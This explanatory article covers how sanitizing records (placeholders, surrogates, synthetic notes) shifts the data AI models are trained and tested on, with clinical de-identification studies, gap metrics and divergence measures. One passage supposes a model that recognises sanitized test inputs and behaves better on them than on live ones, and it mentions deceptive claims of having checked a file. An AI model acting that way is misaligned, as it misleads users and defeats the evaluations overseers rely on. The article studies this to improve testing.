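# When AI models are trained or tested on sanitized data and then meet raw inputs

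## What sanitizing changes in the data

Hospitals, companies and researchers usually sanitize people's records before using them to build or test an AI model. They remove or replace identifiers, which are details that point to a person, such as a name, date, address or telephone number. Once in use, the model receives raw input, with names, typing errors and odd formatting intact. The text used to train or test the model can therefore differ systematically from the text it handles in use. Often the difference is harmless, but sometimes it changes the model's behaviour in ways that tests on sanitized data don't reveal.

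Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because doctors' notes are full of identifiers and privacy rules keep most notes inside the hospital until someone removes those identifiers. The same problem arises when a developer strips personal details from chatbot conversations before studying them.

### One note in four versions

The note in this table is fictional. A de-identifier is a program that finds identifiers in text so that they can be removed or replaced. The second and third rows show what one might produce from the first row, including mistakes.

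| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw | Ruth Parkinson, 67, seen 3 March 2025 at Millbrook Clinic. Mrs Parkinson slipped on ice 24 Feb: L wrist fracture, pain 7/10. Hx Parkinson's disease. Daughter Ellen will collect her. Ring Ruthie on 555-0142 w/ results. |
| Placeholders | [NAME], 67, seen [DATE] at [PLACE]. Mrs [NAME] slipped on ice [DATE]: L wrist fracture, pain [DATE]. Hx [NAME]'s disease. Daughter [NAME] will collect her. Ring Ruthie on [PHONE] w/ results. |
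| Surrogates | Joan Whitfield, 67, seen 14 June 2025 at Oakham Clinic. Mrs Calder slipped on ice 7 June: L wrist fracture, pain 18/1. Hx Doyle's disease. Daughter Priya will collect her. Ring Ruthie on 555-0177 w/ results. |
| Synthetic | Harold Finch, 72, came to Lakeside Medical Center on 11 October 2025. He fell at home two days earlier and fractured his left wrist. He has a history of Parkinson's disease. His son will drive him home. Please call Mr. Finch on 555-0188 with his results. |

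*End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) describes de-identification as usually having two steps. A model first marks the words it classes as identifiers, and a second routine then changes them. Some methods replace each identifier with a placeholder, either the name of its class, as in the second row, or a blank such as ___. Others, called pseudonymization or resynthesis, replace it with a surrogate, an invented but realistic identifier of the same kind.

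Placeholders preserve the clinical events but remove most of the details that connect them. The raw note shows that the patient waited seven days before coming in, but the second row does not. The same placeholder stands for both mother and daughter, so a reader has to work out from the grammar who is who. Numbering the placeholders, with one number per person, would keep the two distinct.

The surrogate version looks like an ordinary note, but it has its own inconsistencies. The program drew a new surname at each mention, so one patient now looks like two, Joan Whitfield and Mrs Calder. It also moved both dates by 103 days, which preserves the week between the fall and the visit but puts her slip on ice in June. Vakili and colleagues give a similar Swedish example, in which a surrogate place name sets a skiing trip somewhere a local would find unlikely.

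Dates and ages need particular care. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) present software that shifts all of a patient's exact dates by the same offset, which preserves the intervals between them. If a date has no day, the software does not guess one, so with an offset of ten days "May 2023" becomes "May/June 2023". It keeps ages in finer units for small children, because recording a two-month-old as "0 years old" is of little use to a paediatrician. When the software had to find the dates and ages itself, it got 3.4% of them wrong in hospital notes and 6.0% in general practice notes.

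A harsher method deletes every sentence in which the de-identifier flags something. It would delete this entire note, because the de-identifier flagged at least one item in each sentence.

The fourth row is a synthetic record, a whole document generated by a program. It belongs to no real patient, so in principle it can't expose one. Vakili and colleagues caution that a text generator may reproduce parts of its training data, and that researchers have a poor understanding of how much sensitive material synthetic text contains. The synthetic record also lacks the original's abbreviations and nickname, so a model trained only on records like it would have no examples of "Hx" or "w/" to learn from.

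In the second and third rows, the program made two kinds of mistake. It missed "Ruthie", and it wrongly replaced clinical information, namely a disease name that matches the patient's surname and a pain score that looks like a date. The surrogate version helps hide the missed name, because a stranger cannot tell that it is the only real name among the invented ones.

### Counting the mistakes

Leave the age aside, and the raw note contains eight identifiers. The de-identifier reported nine items, of which seven were correct. Its recall, the share of true items found, is 7/8, or 0.88. Its precision, the share of reported items that are true, is 7/9, or 0.78. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

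F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

Low recall mainly threatens privacy, while low precision mainly threatens the text's usefulness. F1 weighs recall and precision equally, which may not suit someone who cares far more about one of them.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a de-identifier when few tokens (words or pieces of words) are identifiers. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tested several de-identifiers on 204 Canadian referral letters, in which 7,280 of the 154,069 tokens were identifiers. A program that flagged nothing would have been 95% accurate. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, was 82% accurate, with a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.17. The best performer, the language model Llama 3.3, found 7,214 of the identifier tokens and wrongly flagged 2,404 others, for a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.75.

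These scores don't reflect what a wrongly removed word meant, so deleting "the" counts as much as deleting "Parkinson's". Aghakasiri and colleagues therefore had a computer scientist and a physician review 500 wrong removals for each of three programs. In the referral letters, 14 to 89 of the 500 changed clinical information, depending on the program. In discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of American hospital records, 252 to 444 did. Physicians rated most of these changes as serious.

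Those figures describe the mistakes a program makes but give little indication of how common they are in the text as a whole. Such mistakes can be rare. On 300 Dutch hospital notes, Hellemans and colleagues' best model found 98.9% of identifying characters and removed 0.24% of the other text, mostly stray characters at the edges of real identifiers. In Swedish records, de-identification affected about one clinical term in a hundred, according to earlier work that Vakili and colleagues review. The damage depends heavily on the program and the notes, so a figure from one hospital is a weak guide to another. The Canadian test is also limited because it used sanitized data itself. The identifiers in both of its collections were surrogates that the researchers had put in place of details already removed.

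### Where sanitizing happens, and why

A developer can sanitize the training data, the test data, the live input, or any combination of them. Sanitizing the training data affects what the model learns. Sanitizing the test data does not change the model, but the resulting score may not hold for raw input. Running a de-identifier in front of the deployed model makes the live input more like sanitized test data. This does not remove the problem, though, because the de-identifier must itself process raw text, and its errors, both missed identifiers and wrong deletions, carry over into the model's input.

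Privacy law is a major reason to sanitize data. People whose records train a model have an interest in keeping those records private, and Vakili and colleagues note that models memorize parts of their training data and that attackers can sometimes extract those parts.

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, restricts the use of identifiable patient records but not of properly de-identified ones. The regulation, listed in the government's online eCFR as *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, allows two methods of de-identification. Either an expert determines and documents that the risk of identification is "very small", or the hospital removes a fixed list of identifiers and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. The second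 method, Safe Harbor, would shorten both dates in the note to "2025" and leave the age of 67 unchanged. According to the US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, a doctor's name could also stay, and both methods leave some risk of identification and lose some information.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, limits personal data to what a purpose requires and gives health data extra protection. Its Article 89, *Safeguards and derogations relating to processing for archiving purposes*, requires safeguards for research, which may include pseudonymisation. Researchers must use data that no longer identify anyone if they can reach their goal that way. This condition matters for a model built to find names. The legal meaning of pseudonymisation is also wider than the technical one, covering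 any processing after which nobody can attribute the data to a person without additional information that the holder keeps separately and protects.

Removing identifiers does not settle whether data count as anonymous in Europe. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addressed the question in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that, under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it.

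### The behaviours at stake

Missed identifiers and unsafe or unequal advice are safety problems, while a slightly lower score on some task is not always one. For example, a hospital that shares the second row of the table discloses a patient's nickname. A model might also tell someone with an urgent condition to wait, or give two patients with the same broken wrist different advice because their names suggest different origins. A test that replaces every patient's name with [NAME] cannot detect this unequal treatment.

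With general-purpose chatbots, the concern extends to output that the developer's rules forbid, such as working instructions for a weapon, and to deceptive output, such as telling a user that a file has been checked when the model never opened it. It also extends to behaviour that depends on whether an input looks real. Bracketed markers, or a pain score of 18/1, are signs that someone has processed the text. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested, could behave well on sanitized conversations and worse on live ones, so sanitizing would hide the behaviour that the test was meant to find.

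### Two kinds of distribution shift

All of these are possible results of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a model's training or tests and the inputs it meets in use. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the right answer. The probability of meeting a given pair has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), describes which inputs occur and how often. The second, p(y | x), describes how the right answer depends on the input. When only p(x) changes, statisticians call it covariate shift. A change in p(y | x) is usually called concept shift.

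Suppose the task is to decide whether the patient has a broken wrist. The answer is yes for the raw note and stays yes when a placeholder or surrogate replaces the name, because all three versions contain "wrist fracture". The replacement changes the text without changing how it relates to the correct answer. A model may still make mistakes because the brackets are unfamiliar, but the note contains all the information it needs. This fits Vakili and colleagues' finding that Swedish training data with surrogates stayed useful for five clinical tasks.

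If the task is to find names, placeholders remove what the model is supposed to find. The only real name left in the second row is the one the de-identifier missed, and a model trained on such notes could learn that names come in square brackets, which is useless on raw text. Surrogates give the model names to find again, but if the answer key lists only what the de-identifier replaced, "Ruthie" counts as an ordinary word and the "Doyle" in "Doyle's disease" counts as a person. Training on more notes with the same faults would only reinforce these errors. Performance can drop substantially even with surrogates. In an early experiment that Vakili and colleagues cite, F1 on unaltered text fell from 0.862 to 0.728 when the training data contained surrogates.

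Sanitizing can also change the relation between text and answer in a diagnosis task, which blurs the line between the two tasks. If the question is whether the patient has Parkinson's disease and the answer comes from her chart, the second row pairs a "yes" with a text that no longer names the illness, solely because the de-identifier removed a term it should have kept.

A change in the inputs alone can also lower performance substantially. Hellemans and colleagues tested de-identification systems on hospital notes, then on 100 notes from a Belgian general practice, using the same guideline for what counted as an identifier. Every system found a smaller share of the identifiers in the general-practice notes. Recall fell from 98.9% to 87.0% for the model trained on hospital notes, and from 84.2% to 60.8% for a general-purpose language model. Both sets consisted of real clinical notes, so sanitizing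 cannot explain the drop. Anyone who compares a score on one hospital's sanitized notes with a score on another clinic's raw notes risks mistaking a difference between the institutions for an effect of sanitizing.

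## Comparing raw and sanitized data in a four-way test

Researchers can separate the effect of sanitizing from differences between institutions by using a single collection of records and keeping a raw and a sanitized version of each. They train one model on the raw versions and another on the sanitized versions, then test both models on both versions of records that neither has seen. This gives four scores, one for each pairing of training and test data.

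### The training gap and the test gap

Write M(*a*, *b*) for the score of a model trained on data of type *a* and tested on data of type *b*. The training gap compares two models on the same raw test:

Training gap = M(raw, raw) − M(sanitized, raw)

A positive value is the performance a developer gives up in deployment by training on sanitized data. The test gap compares one model's scores on two tests:

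Test gap = M(*a*, sanitized) − M(*a*, raw)

A positive test gap means the sanitized test overstates how well the model performs on raw input. Each of the two models has its own gap.

### A de-identifier from 2010

Yeniterzi, Aberdeen and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of personal identifier resynthesis on clinical text de-identification*, tested all four combinations of raw and sanitized training and test data. They used laboratory reports, medication orders, discharge summaries and clinical notes from the files of more than 500 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Their model was the MITRE Identification Scrubber Toolkit (MIST), an open-source de-identifier that learns from examples and can also replace identifiers with surrogates. MIST is much older than the language models behind many current de-identifiers, so its scores are not a guide to how a new system would perform.

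| | Tested on raw records | Tested on surrogate records |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw records | F1 0.960, accuracy 0.990 | F1 0.862, accuracy 0.989 |
| Trained on surrogate records | F1 0.728, accuracy 0.942 | F1 0.980, accuracy 0.998 |

The training gap is 0.960 − 0.728 = 0.232. For the model trained on surrogates, the test gap is 0.980 − 0.728 = 0.252. A team that had only surrogate records would have measured an F1 of 0.98 and then deployed a de-identifier that scored 0.73 on real notes.

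A team that saw only the two matched cells, raw with raw and surrogate with surrogate, would have drawn a different wrong conclusion. Since 0.980 is higher than 0.960, surrogates would seem to have helped. But the difference between the matched cells is just the test gap minus the training gap:

M(sanitized, sanitized) − M(raw, raw) = 0.252 − 0.232 = 0.020

Two large gaps almost cancel, and what remains looks like a small improvement.

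For the model trained on raw records, the test gap is negative, at 0.862 − 0.960 = −0.098. The surrogate test therefore understated this model's performance and overstated the other's, so no fixed correction would convert scores on surrogate records into scores on raw ones.

Yeniterzi and colleagues concluded that resynthesis makes the data more regular and less "realistic". In MIST, a component called a replacer generates the new phrases using a set strategy, according to its *General Deidentification Customizations*. A plausible explanation is that the model learned the replacer's habits, such as a preferred way of writing dates, and was then tested on notes by clinicians who wrote them differently. Vakili and colleagues describe a later Swedish experiment in which recall fell similarly, from 85% to 50%.

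Vakili and colleagues cite the Vanderbilt study, an early experiment, as showing a fall in F1 from 0.862 to 0.728, but those scores come from different tests. The raw-trained model scored 0.862 on surrogate records, and the surrogate-trained model scored 0.728 on raw records. When both models were tested on raw records, F1 fell from 0.960 to 0.728, a loss of 0.232 rather than 0.134.

Most of the failure does not show up in accuracy because, as in the Canadian referral letters, most words are not identifiers. Even the worst combination of training and test data had an accuracy of 0.942. When the raw-trained model was tested on surrogate instead of raw data, its accuracy fell by only 0.001, while its F1 fell by 0.098.

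### Other tasks, other gaps

Sanitizing most directly disturbs the task of finding identifiers, and the gaps can be much smaller on other tasks. In *Cloaked Classifiers*, Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to rate, on a five-level scale, how strongly online posts about radical causes urge readers to act. Annotators replaced the identifiers by hand and tried to choose surrogates that kept the sound, length or wordplay of the originals. The researchers measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, on a scale from 0 to 100. On raw English posts, the raw-trained model scored 64.63 and the surrogate-trained model 64.80, a training gap of −0.17. The surrogate-trained model's test gap was 0.66. In French, the training gap was 1.68 and the test gap 0.75.

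Replacing each identifier with the name of its category did worse, with a training gap of 4.72 in English and 3.34 in French. Using one placeholder for every identifier gave a gap of 0.82 in English and −0.76 in French. It isn't obvious why naming the category should do more harm than discarding it. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so this ranking may not be reliable.

The small number of replacements also made a large gap unlikely on the French test set, which contained 158 replaced identifiers in 526 posts. At least 368 posts were therefore the same in both versions. A gap averaged over all the posts can be smaller than the gap among the posts that changed, so both are worth reporting.

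With tables of personal data, the loss can be worst when a model is trained on original data and then used on sanitized data. In *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data*, Lange, Vidanage and colleagues (2026) sanitized four public datasets, on credit, income, diabetes and employment, by keeping some values, making others coarser (an age of 52 became "50–59") and deleting the rest. They also compared several ways of filling in the coarse and missing values before training. With the best of these, models trained on sanitized tables and used on original ones performed close to models trained and used on original tables, except on credit, the smallest dataset. Models trained on original tables and used on sanitized ones did clearly worse on all four datasets.

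Deleting someone's age from the input removes information, which might have caused some of that loss whatever the training data. But in the fourth cell, models trained and tested on sanitized tables kept much of their performance, so Lange and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the mismatch between training and test data. Their result matters to anyone who plans to sanitize the live input of a model trained on raw data.

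### When a cell is missing

Researchers who work from a public sanitized dataset can usually test only one of the four combinations, a model both trained and tested on sanitized data. That score alone doesn't show how the model would perform on raw input.

Adding a raw test for the same model reveals its test gap, but does not show whether training on raw data would have closed it. The raw notes may simply be harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, analysed this problem for models that move from any source domain to any target domain. They define two quantities:

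Source drop = M(source, source) − M(source, target)

Target drop = M(target, target) − M(source, target)

If the source is sanitized data and the target is raw data, the source drop is the test gap and the target drop is the training gap.

In the paper's thought experiment, a model scores 90 in its own domain and 75 in each of two new ones. Models trained in the new domains would score 80 in the first and 70 in the second. The source drop is 15 points in both cases. The target drop is 5 points in the first domain and −5 in the second, where the original model outperforms the one trained there.

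Calderon and colleagues then measured more than 14,000 shifts across seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models, which are trained further on the task, the difference in difficulty between the domains explained at least 75% of the variation in source drop in five of the seven tasks. It explained at most 60% of the variation in target drop in any task. A large test gap is therefore a good reason to distrust the sanitized score, but weak evidence that sanitized training data made the model worse on raw inputs.

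They also tested language models that learned the task only from a few examples in the prompt. Here the examples take the place of the training data, so the same four cells apply. The average drops were generally smaller than for fine-tuned models, though some individual shifts still caused large drops.

Other studies leave out the sanitized tests. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) compares models trained on real and on synthetic records, using a real test set for both. Its "utility gap" is the absolute difference between the two average scores. This is the training gap without its sign, so it doesn't show which training data led to the better score. The measure helps assess whether synthetic records can replace real ones in training, but not whether a synthetic test set would give a trustworthy score.

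Choosing a method by its matched score can also lead to a poor choice. *Turning the Tables* (2022) compares several programs that generate artificial versions of a dataset, and selects among them by the score of a model trained and tested on generated data. The winning program also scored best when only the test set was artificial, but some of the rejected programs produced slightly better training sets for a model tested on the original data. A developer who needed training data would have done better to choose by how well models trained on the generated data scored on the original.

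### Holding everything else fixed

The training gap measures the effect of sanitizing only if the two models differ in nothing else. They need the same records, train-test split, settings and amount of training. For this reason, Brundage (2026), who studied the de-identification of veterinary notes, distinguished adding synthetic notes to the real labelled notes from substituting them for real notes. Adding them also gives the model more training, whereas substituting them does not have to. If a developer adds 5,000 synthetic notes and recall rises, the extra training may explain the entire increase.

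Each patient's notes should also all go in either the training set or the test set. If Mrs Parkinson has notes in both, a de-identifier trained on raw notes can recognize her surname from training, while one trained on surrogates cannot. This would make the training gap look larger than it would be for new patients.

Training also has a random element, so two runs on identical data can give different scores. Riabi and colleagues trained each model five times and reported the spread. Lange and colleagues used one fixed random seed, which lets others reproduce their numbers but doesn't show how much a different seed would change them.

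Even a careful four-way test compares averages over many records. To find out whether changing one name alters one answer, researchers need to compare the model's answers to the same input with and without that change.

### How small a gap is small enough

A developer who hopes to use sanitized data wants to show that the gaps are negligible. Researchers often support such a claim by reporting "no significant difference", and Vakili and colleagues review several studies that did so. The phrase means the results are compatible with a gap of zero, but they may also be compatible with a large gap, especially if the experiment was small or noisy.

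If the spreads that Riabi and colleagues report are standard deviations over the five runs, the 90% confidence interval for the training gap with hand-chosen surrogates is about −2.6 to 2.3 points in English and about −2.5 to 5.8 in French. Both intervals include zero, so neither gap is significant, but the French results are consistent with a loss of more than five points.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the gap is negligible. Before seeing any scores, the researcher chooses an equivalence margin, the largest acceptable gap. The two conditions count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. With a margin of three points, the English result would pass and the French one would fail. If only a loss matters, the researcher needs to check only the upper end of the interval, which statisticians call a non-inferiority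 test. Even the English pass would be provisional, because these intervals reflect only the variation between training runs and leave out the uncertainty from the sample of posts.

The margin should depend on how much harm a gap would cause. Hirschman and Aberdeen (2010), in *Measuring Risk and Information Preservation*, objected that the usual scores for de-identifiers leave open "how good do they need to be", and called for measures of re-identification risk. As a rough start, suppose a hospital plans to release 10,000 notes with ten identifiers in each. Each 0.01 drop in recall would then expose 1,000 more identifiers. If the hospital would tolerate at most 200 more missed identifiers than with a raw-trained de-identifier, its margin is 0.002. The margin has to apply to recall rather than F1, because F1 can stay level while recall falls and precision rises.

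Another reference point is the recall that institutions have already accepted. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification in a single center* cites a recall of 0.943 for the method used to de-identify the public MIMIC hospital records, and reports similar performance from several newer systems. It also argues that perfect removal is unlikely without much more effort, since human annotators disagree and make mistakes too. Past acceptance doesn't show how much harm followed, though. To assess that, the paper recommends simulated attacks, such as trying to link redacted records to public data.

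Basing the margin on the experiment's noise is a bad idea, because a noisier study would then have an easier standard to meet. Choosing the margin after seeing the scores is no better, because it could then be set wide enough for almost any gap to pass.

A strict margin also requires a large test set. If two de-identifiers each have a recall of 0.95 and their errors are independent, the test needs about 2,600 identifiers for a 90% interval around a measured gap of zero to fit within ±0.01. For ±0.002, it needs about 64,000. The real requirement could be higher, because a program that misses a nickname once will often miss it again in the same patient's notes.

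## Estimating the difference when raw data have no labels

Every score in a four-way test requires labels. A hospital often can't label its raw notes, because that takes trained staff who are allowed to see patients' names. It may still agree to run a program over the notes on its own computers and share only summary numbers. Without labels, the program can compare p(x) in the raw and sanitized collections to measure how much the inputs differ, but it can't measure the training gap or the test gap.

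### Comparing word frequencies

The simplest comparison counts words. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) takes two lists of word frequencies, P and Q, and compares each with their average, M:

M = (P + Q) / 2

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The sums run over all words, and a word with a frequency of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result ranges from 0 bits, when the frequencies are identical, to 1 bit, when the collections share no words.

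Suppose the two collections contain only three tokens, "fracture", "[NAME]" and "Ruth". Their frequencies are (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the sanitized text and (0.5, 0, 0.5) in the raw text.

1. The average is M = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).
2. For the sanitized text, the sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.5) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.
3. For the raw text, the sum is also 0.5, with "Ruth" in place of "[NAME]".
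4. JSD = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

Here sanitizing replaced half the tokens, and the divergence is 0.5 bits. The divergence always equals the fraction of tokens replaced if the new tokens never occur in the raw text and the old ones disappear completely. In the Canadian referral letters that Aghakasiri and colleagues used, 4.7% of tokens were identifiers, so replacing them all with placeholders would give a divergence of only about 0.05 bits, even though it would remove every example that a name-finding model needs.

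The choice of words to count also matters. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) left out very common words such as "the" and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. This suits a comparison of topics, but in hospital notes it could discard most surnames, which are among the words that sanitizing changes. Published values are hard to compare because some programs use natural logarithms, which would turn the 0.5 bits above into 0.35, and others report the square root, which would turn it into 0.71.

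### Comparing embeddings

Comparing word counts treats "Ruth" as being as different from "Joan" as from "fracture", but embeddings take meaning into account. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A program can embed every note and measure the distance between the average embedding of the raw notes and that of the sanitized notes.

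Two collections can have the same average and still differ, for instance if one is much more varied. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences because it compares notes in pairs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, score the similarity of two inputs as exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between them and σ is a scale set from the typical distance in the data. The score is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then:

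MMD² = mean similarity within the raw notes + mean similarity within the sanitized notes − 2 × mean similarity between raw and sanitized notes

If similarity averages 0.60 within each collection and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. To check whether chance could produce such a value, the program shuffles the "raw" and "sanitized" tags many times and recalculates MMD² after each shuffle.

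The result depends on the model that computes the embeddings. If that model places all first names close together, a switch from real names to surrogates will barely change the result. Missing the switch may not matter for a program that detects fractures, but it could matter a great deal for a de-identifier that has learned the surrogate generator's patterns.

### Training a classifier to tell them apart

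Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn the comparison into a prediction task:

1. Tag every sanitized note 0 and every raw note 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the notes and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier to predict the tag.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the score expected from guessing.

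The tags record only where each note came from, so nobody has to read the notes. With 400 test notes, a classifier accuracy above about 54% would be significantly better than chance at the 5% level. The classifier's confidence shows which notes differ most, and its most influential features help explain why. Developers can use the same kind of test to check whether simulated tool calls (the requests a model sends to other software) can be distinguished from real ones.

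If the collections are two versions of the same records, both versions of a note should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise a classifier that has memorized Mrs Parkinson's fall from her raw note may label the sanitized copy as raw, which would hide a real difference. The classifier can also identify a sanitized note from a single placeholder bracket, so a perfect score may not be evidence of any other difference. Hiding the brackets and retraining the classifier would show whether other differences remain.

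Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, used all three kinds of measure to compare 62,901 real notes from an American housing agency with 3,137 synthetic ones. They calculated JSD over twelve types of sentence, such as a referral or a client's response, rather than over words. JSD was only 0.018 and MMD² was 0.024, yet a classifier separated the notes easily, with an AUC of 0.966. Given a random real note and a random synthetic one, it would rank them correctly 96.6% of the time. These results are compatible because a classifier can use any small sign that recurs across notes. People may miss such signs. When eight social workers each judged whether three notes were real, they were right 15 times out of 24, and seven of them took a short synthetic note for a real one.

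The synthetic notes were still useful for training. A model trained on them to identify a client's most urgent need scored a macro-F1 of 0.438 on real notes, which is 83% of the 0.528 scored by a model trained on real notes. The second model had about 16 times as many training notes, which may explain part of the gap. But a program had labeled the real notes, and its output had also shaped the synthetic ones, which may have inflated the first model's score.

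Lin and colleagues also generated notes from one-line prompts. These notes were four times as far from the real notes as the main synthetic collection by JSD, and seven times as far by MMD². But when each collection supplied 162 training notes, the macro-F1 scores differed only slightly, at 0.269 for the one-line prompts and 0.295 for the main collection.

### How well distance predicts lost performance

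Kashyap and colleagues tested 12 distance measures on about 130 pairs of domains, such as reviews of books and reviews of cameras. For each pair, they trained a model in one domain, tested it in the other, and recorded how far its score fell. The correlation between Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and the fall was 0.41 for labelling parts of speech, 0.48 for finding names and 0.71 for judging sentiment. For a distance based on a classifier's errors, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.54. The cosine distance between embeddings predicted the fall poorly, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.22, and no measure was best on all three tasks.

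JSD may be a better guide to the training gap than to the test gap. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues with fine-tuned sentiment models, JSD had a correlation of 0.73 with the target drop (the training gap) and 0.43 with the source drop (the test gap). For models that decided whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.02. For language models that learned the task from examples in the prompt, no correlation exceeded 0.26. A low divergence is therefore weak evidence that a score on sanitized data will hold on raw input.

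Those studies compared topics and genres, but Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026), in *Measuring the gap*, compared synthetic and real text for de-identification. They used five language models to write synthetic medical fragments of two or three sentences, and a sixth to rate their quality. Over 30 rounds, highly rated fragments became examples for the next round. The researchers then trained two smaller language models, BioClinicalBERT and DeBERTa, to find one type of identifier at a time.

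These models were tested on held-out synthetic fragments and three outside collections, including i2b2, a benchmark of American clinical notes. The table shows average F1 after training on 20,000 synthetic fragments.

| Identifier | Synthetic test | i2b2 test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.997 | 0.027 | 0.970 |
| Contact details | 0.998 | 0.103 | 0.895 |
| Date | 0.945 | 0.430 | 0.515 |
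| Person | 0.875 | 0.304 | 0.571 |

A developer with only the synthetic test would have believed that the address model was almost perfect. On clinical notes it found almost nothing.

Cornelius and Rinaldi calculated 24 measures of the difference between training and test text, and correlated each with lost F1, which is the best score of a model trained on real data minus the average score of models trained on synthetic data. Lost F1 is similar to the training gap but not identical, because the models in the comparison all learned from either a collection of legal documents or Ai4Privacy, which is itself synthetic, and none learned from i2b2.

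The best predictors of lost F1 were the JSD of single words and of word pairs, both with a correlation of 0.54. Differences in vocabulary variety, reading level and predictability to a language model had correlations of 0.51 to 0.53, and the embedding measures had correlations of about 0.5. The proportion of shared vocabulary had a correlation of −0.47, so more shared words went with a smaller loss. Capital letters, punctuation and special characters showed no clear pattern.

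If the correlation of 0.54 is a Pearson correlation, as the article's text states, JSD accounts for only about 29% of the variation in lost F1. A figure caption instead calls the values Spearman correlations, which compare only rankings. The analysis also mixes tests on a model's own kind of data with tests on unfamiliar collections, and most of the measures separate these two groups sharply. A measure could therefore correlate moderately with lost F1 just by detecting that a collection is unfamiliar, without predicting which unfamiliar collection would lower F1 the most.

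The correlations were stronger in an ablation, which changed one part of the procedure at a time: the quality threshold, the ratio of synthetic to legal text, or the model that generated the fragments. The researchers scored the results only on unfamiliar collections. The correlation with lost F1 was −0.78 for shared vocabulary, 0.72 for a measure based on clusters of embeddings, and 0.71 for the JSD of single words. Shared vocabulary may therefore be more useful for choosing among versions of a synthetic dataset than for forecasting a score at a new hospital.

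None of this work tested authentic identifiers in clinical notes. The i2b2 notes are real, but their identifiers are surrogates, as Lee, Dobbins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems*. The clinical results therefore cover the difference between synthetic and sanitized text. They don't measure the difference between sanitized and raw text, which can be large, as it was in the Vanderbilt experiment.

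Lee and colleagues trained a de-identifier on i2b2 and similar notes from one hospital group, in which surrogates had replaced the real identifiers, and tested it on University of Washington notes with authentic identifiers. It scored an F1 of 78.5 out of 100, compared with 91.1 for one trained on the Washington notes. A de-identifier trained on the Washington notes scored 73.9 on the hospital group's notes, compared with 88.6 for one trained locally. Both the institution and the type of identifier changed in each test, so the experiment can't show how much of either loss came from the surrogates.

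### Why reweighting cannot supply missing words

A developer who has labels for the sanitized notes might try to estimate the raw score itself. One method is importance weighting, which counts a labelled example more heavily if inputs like it are more common in the raw data:

w(x) = p_raw(x) / p_sanitized(x)

Suppose 80% of the sanitized notes are short and 20% are long, while the raw notes are split evenly. Each short note then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each long one 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If a model is 95% accurate on short notes and 75% accurate on long ones, its accuracy is 91% on the sanitized notes, and the reweighted estimate for the raw notes is 85%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this method assumes p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, is the same for both sets. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under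 Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing methods adjust only for differences a model can detect in the text. If the patients described in the raw notes are sicker in ways the notes don't record, reweighting won't correct for that.

A more basic problem is that weighting cannot account for tokens that sanitizing removed. In the three-token example, "fracture" gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and "[NAME]" gets 0 / 0.5 = 0. "Ruth" would need a weight of 0.5 / 0, which is undefined, and the sanitized set contains no "Ruth" to weight. Suppose a model errs on 2% of occurrences of "fracture" and 60% of occurrences of "Ruth". Its true error rate on raw text is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 31%. The weighted sum over the sanitized text is only 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%, because it omits the errors on "Ruth". The same would happen with a date format that clinicians use but the surrogate generator never produces.

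Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved the general result that when the test data include cases that cannot occur in the training data, the weighted loss is always lower than the true loss, provided that every example has some positive loss. They set aside the test-like examples that fall outside the training data and add the loss on those examples separately, which requires labels for at least a few of them. In a toy problem with four regions, two of them absent from training, one labelled point per region was enough for this method to work where ordinary weighting failed.

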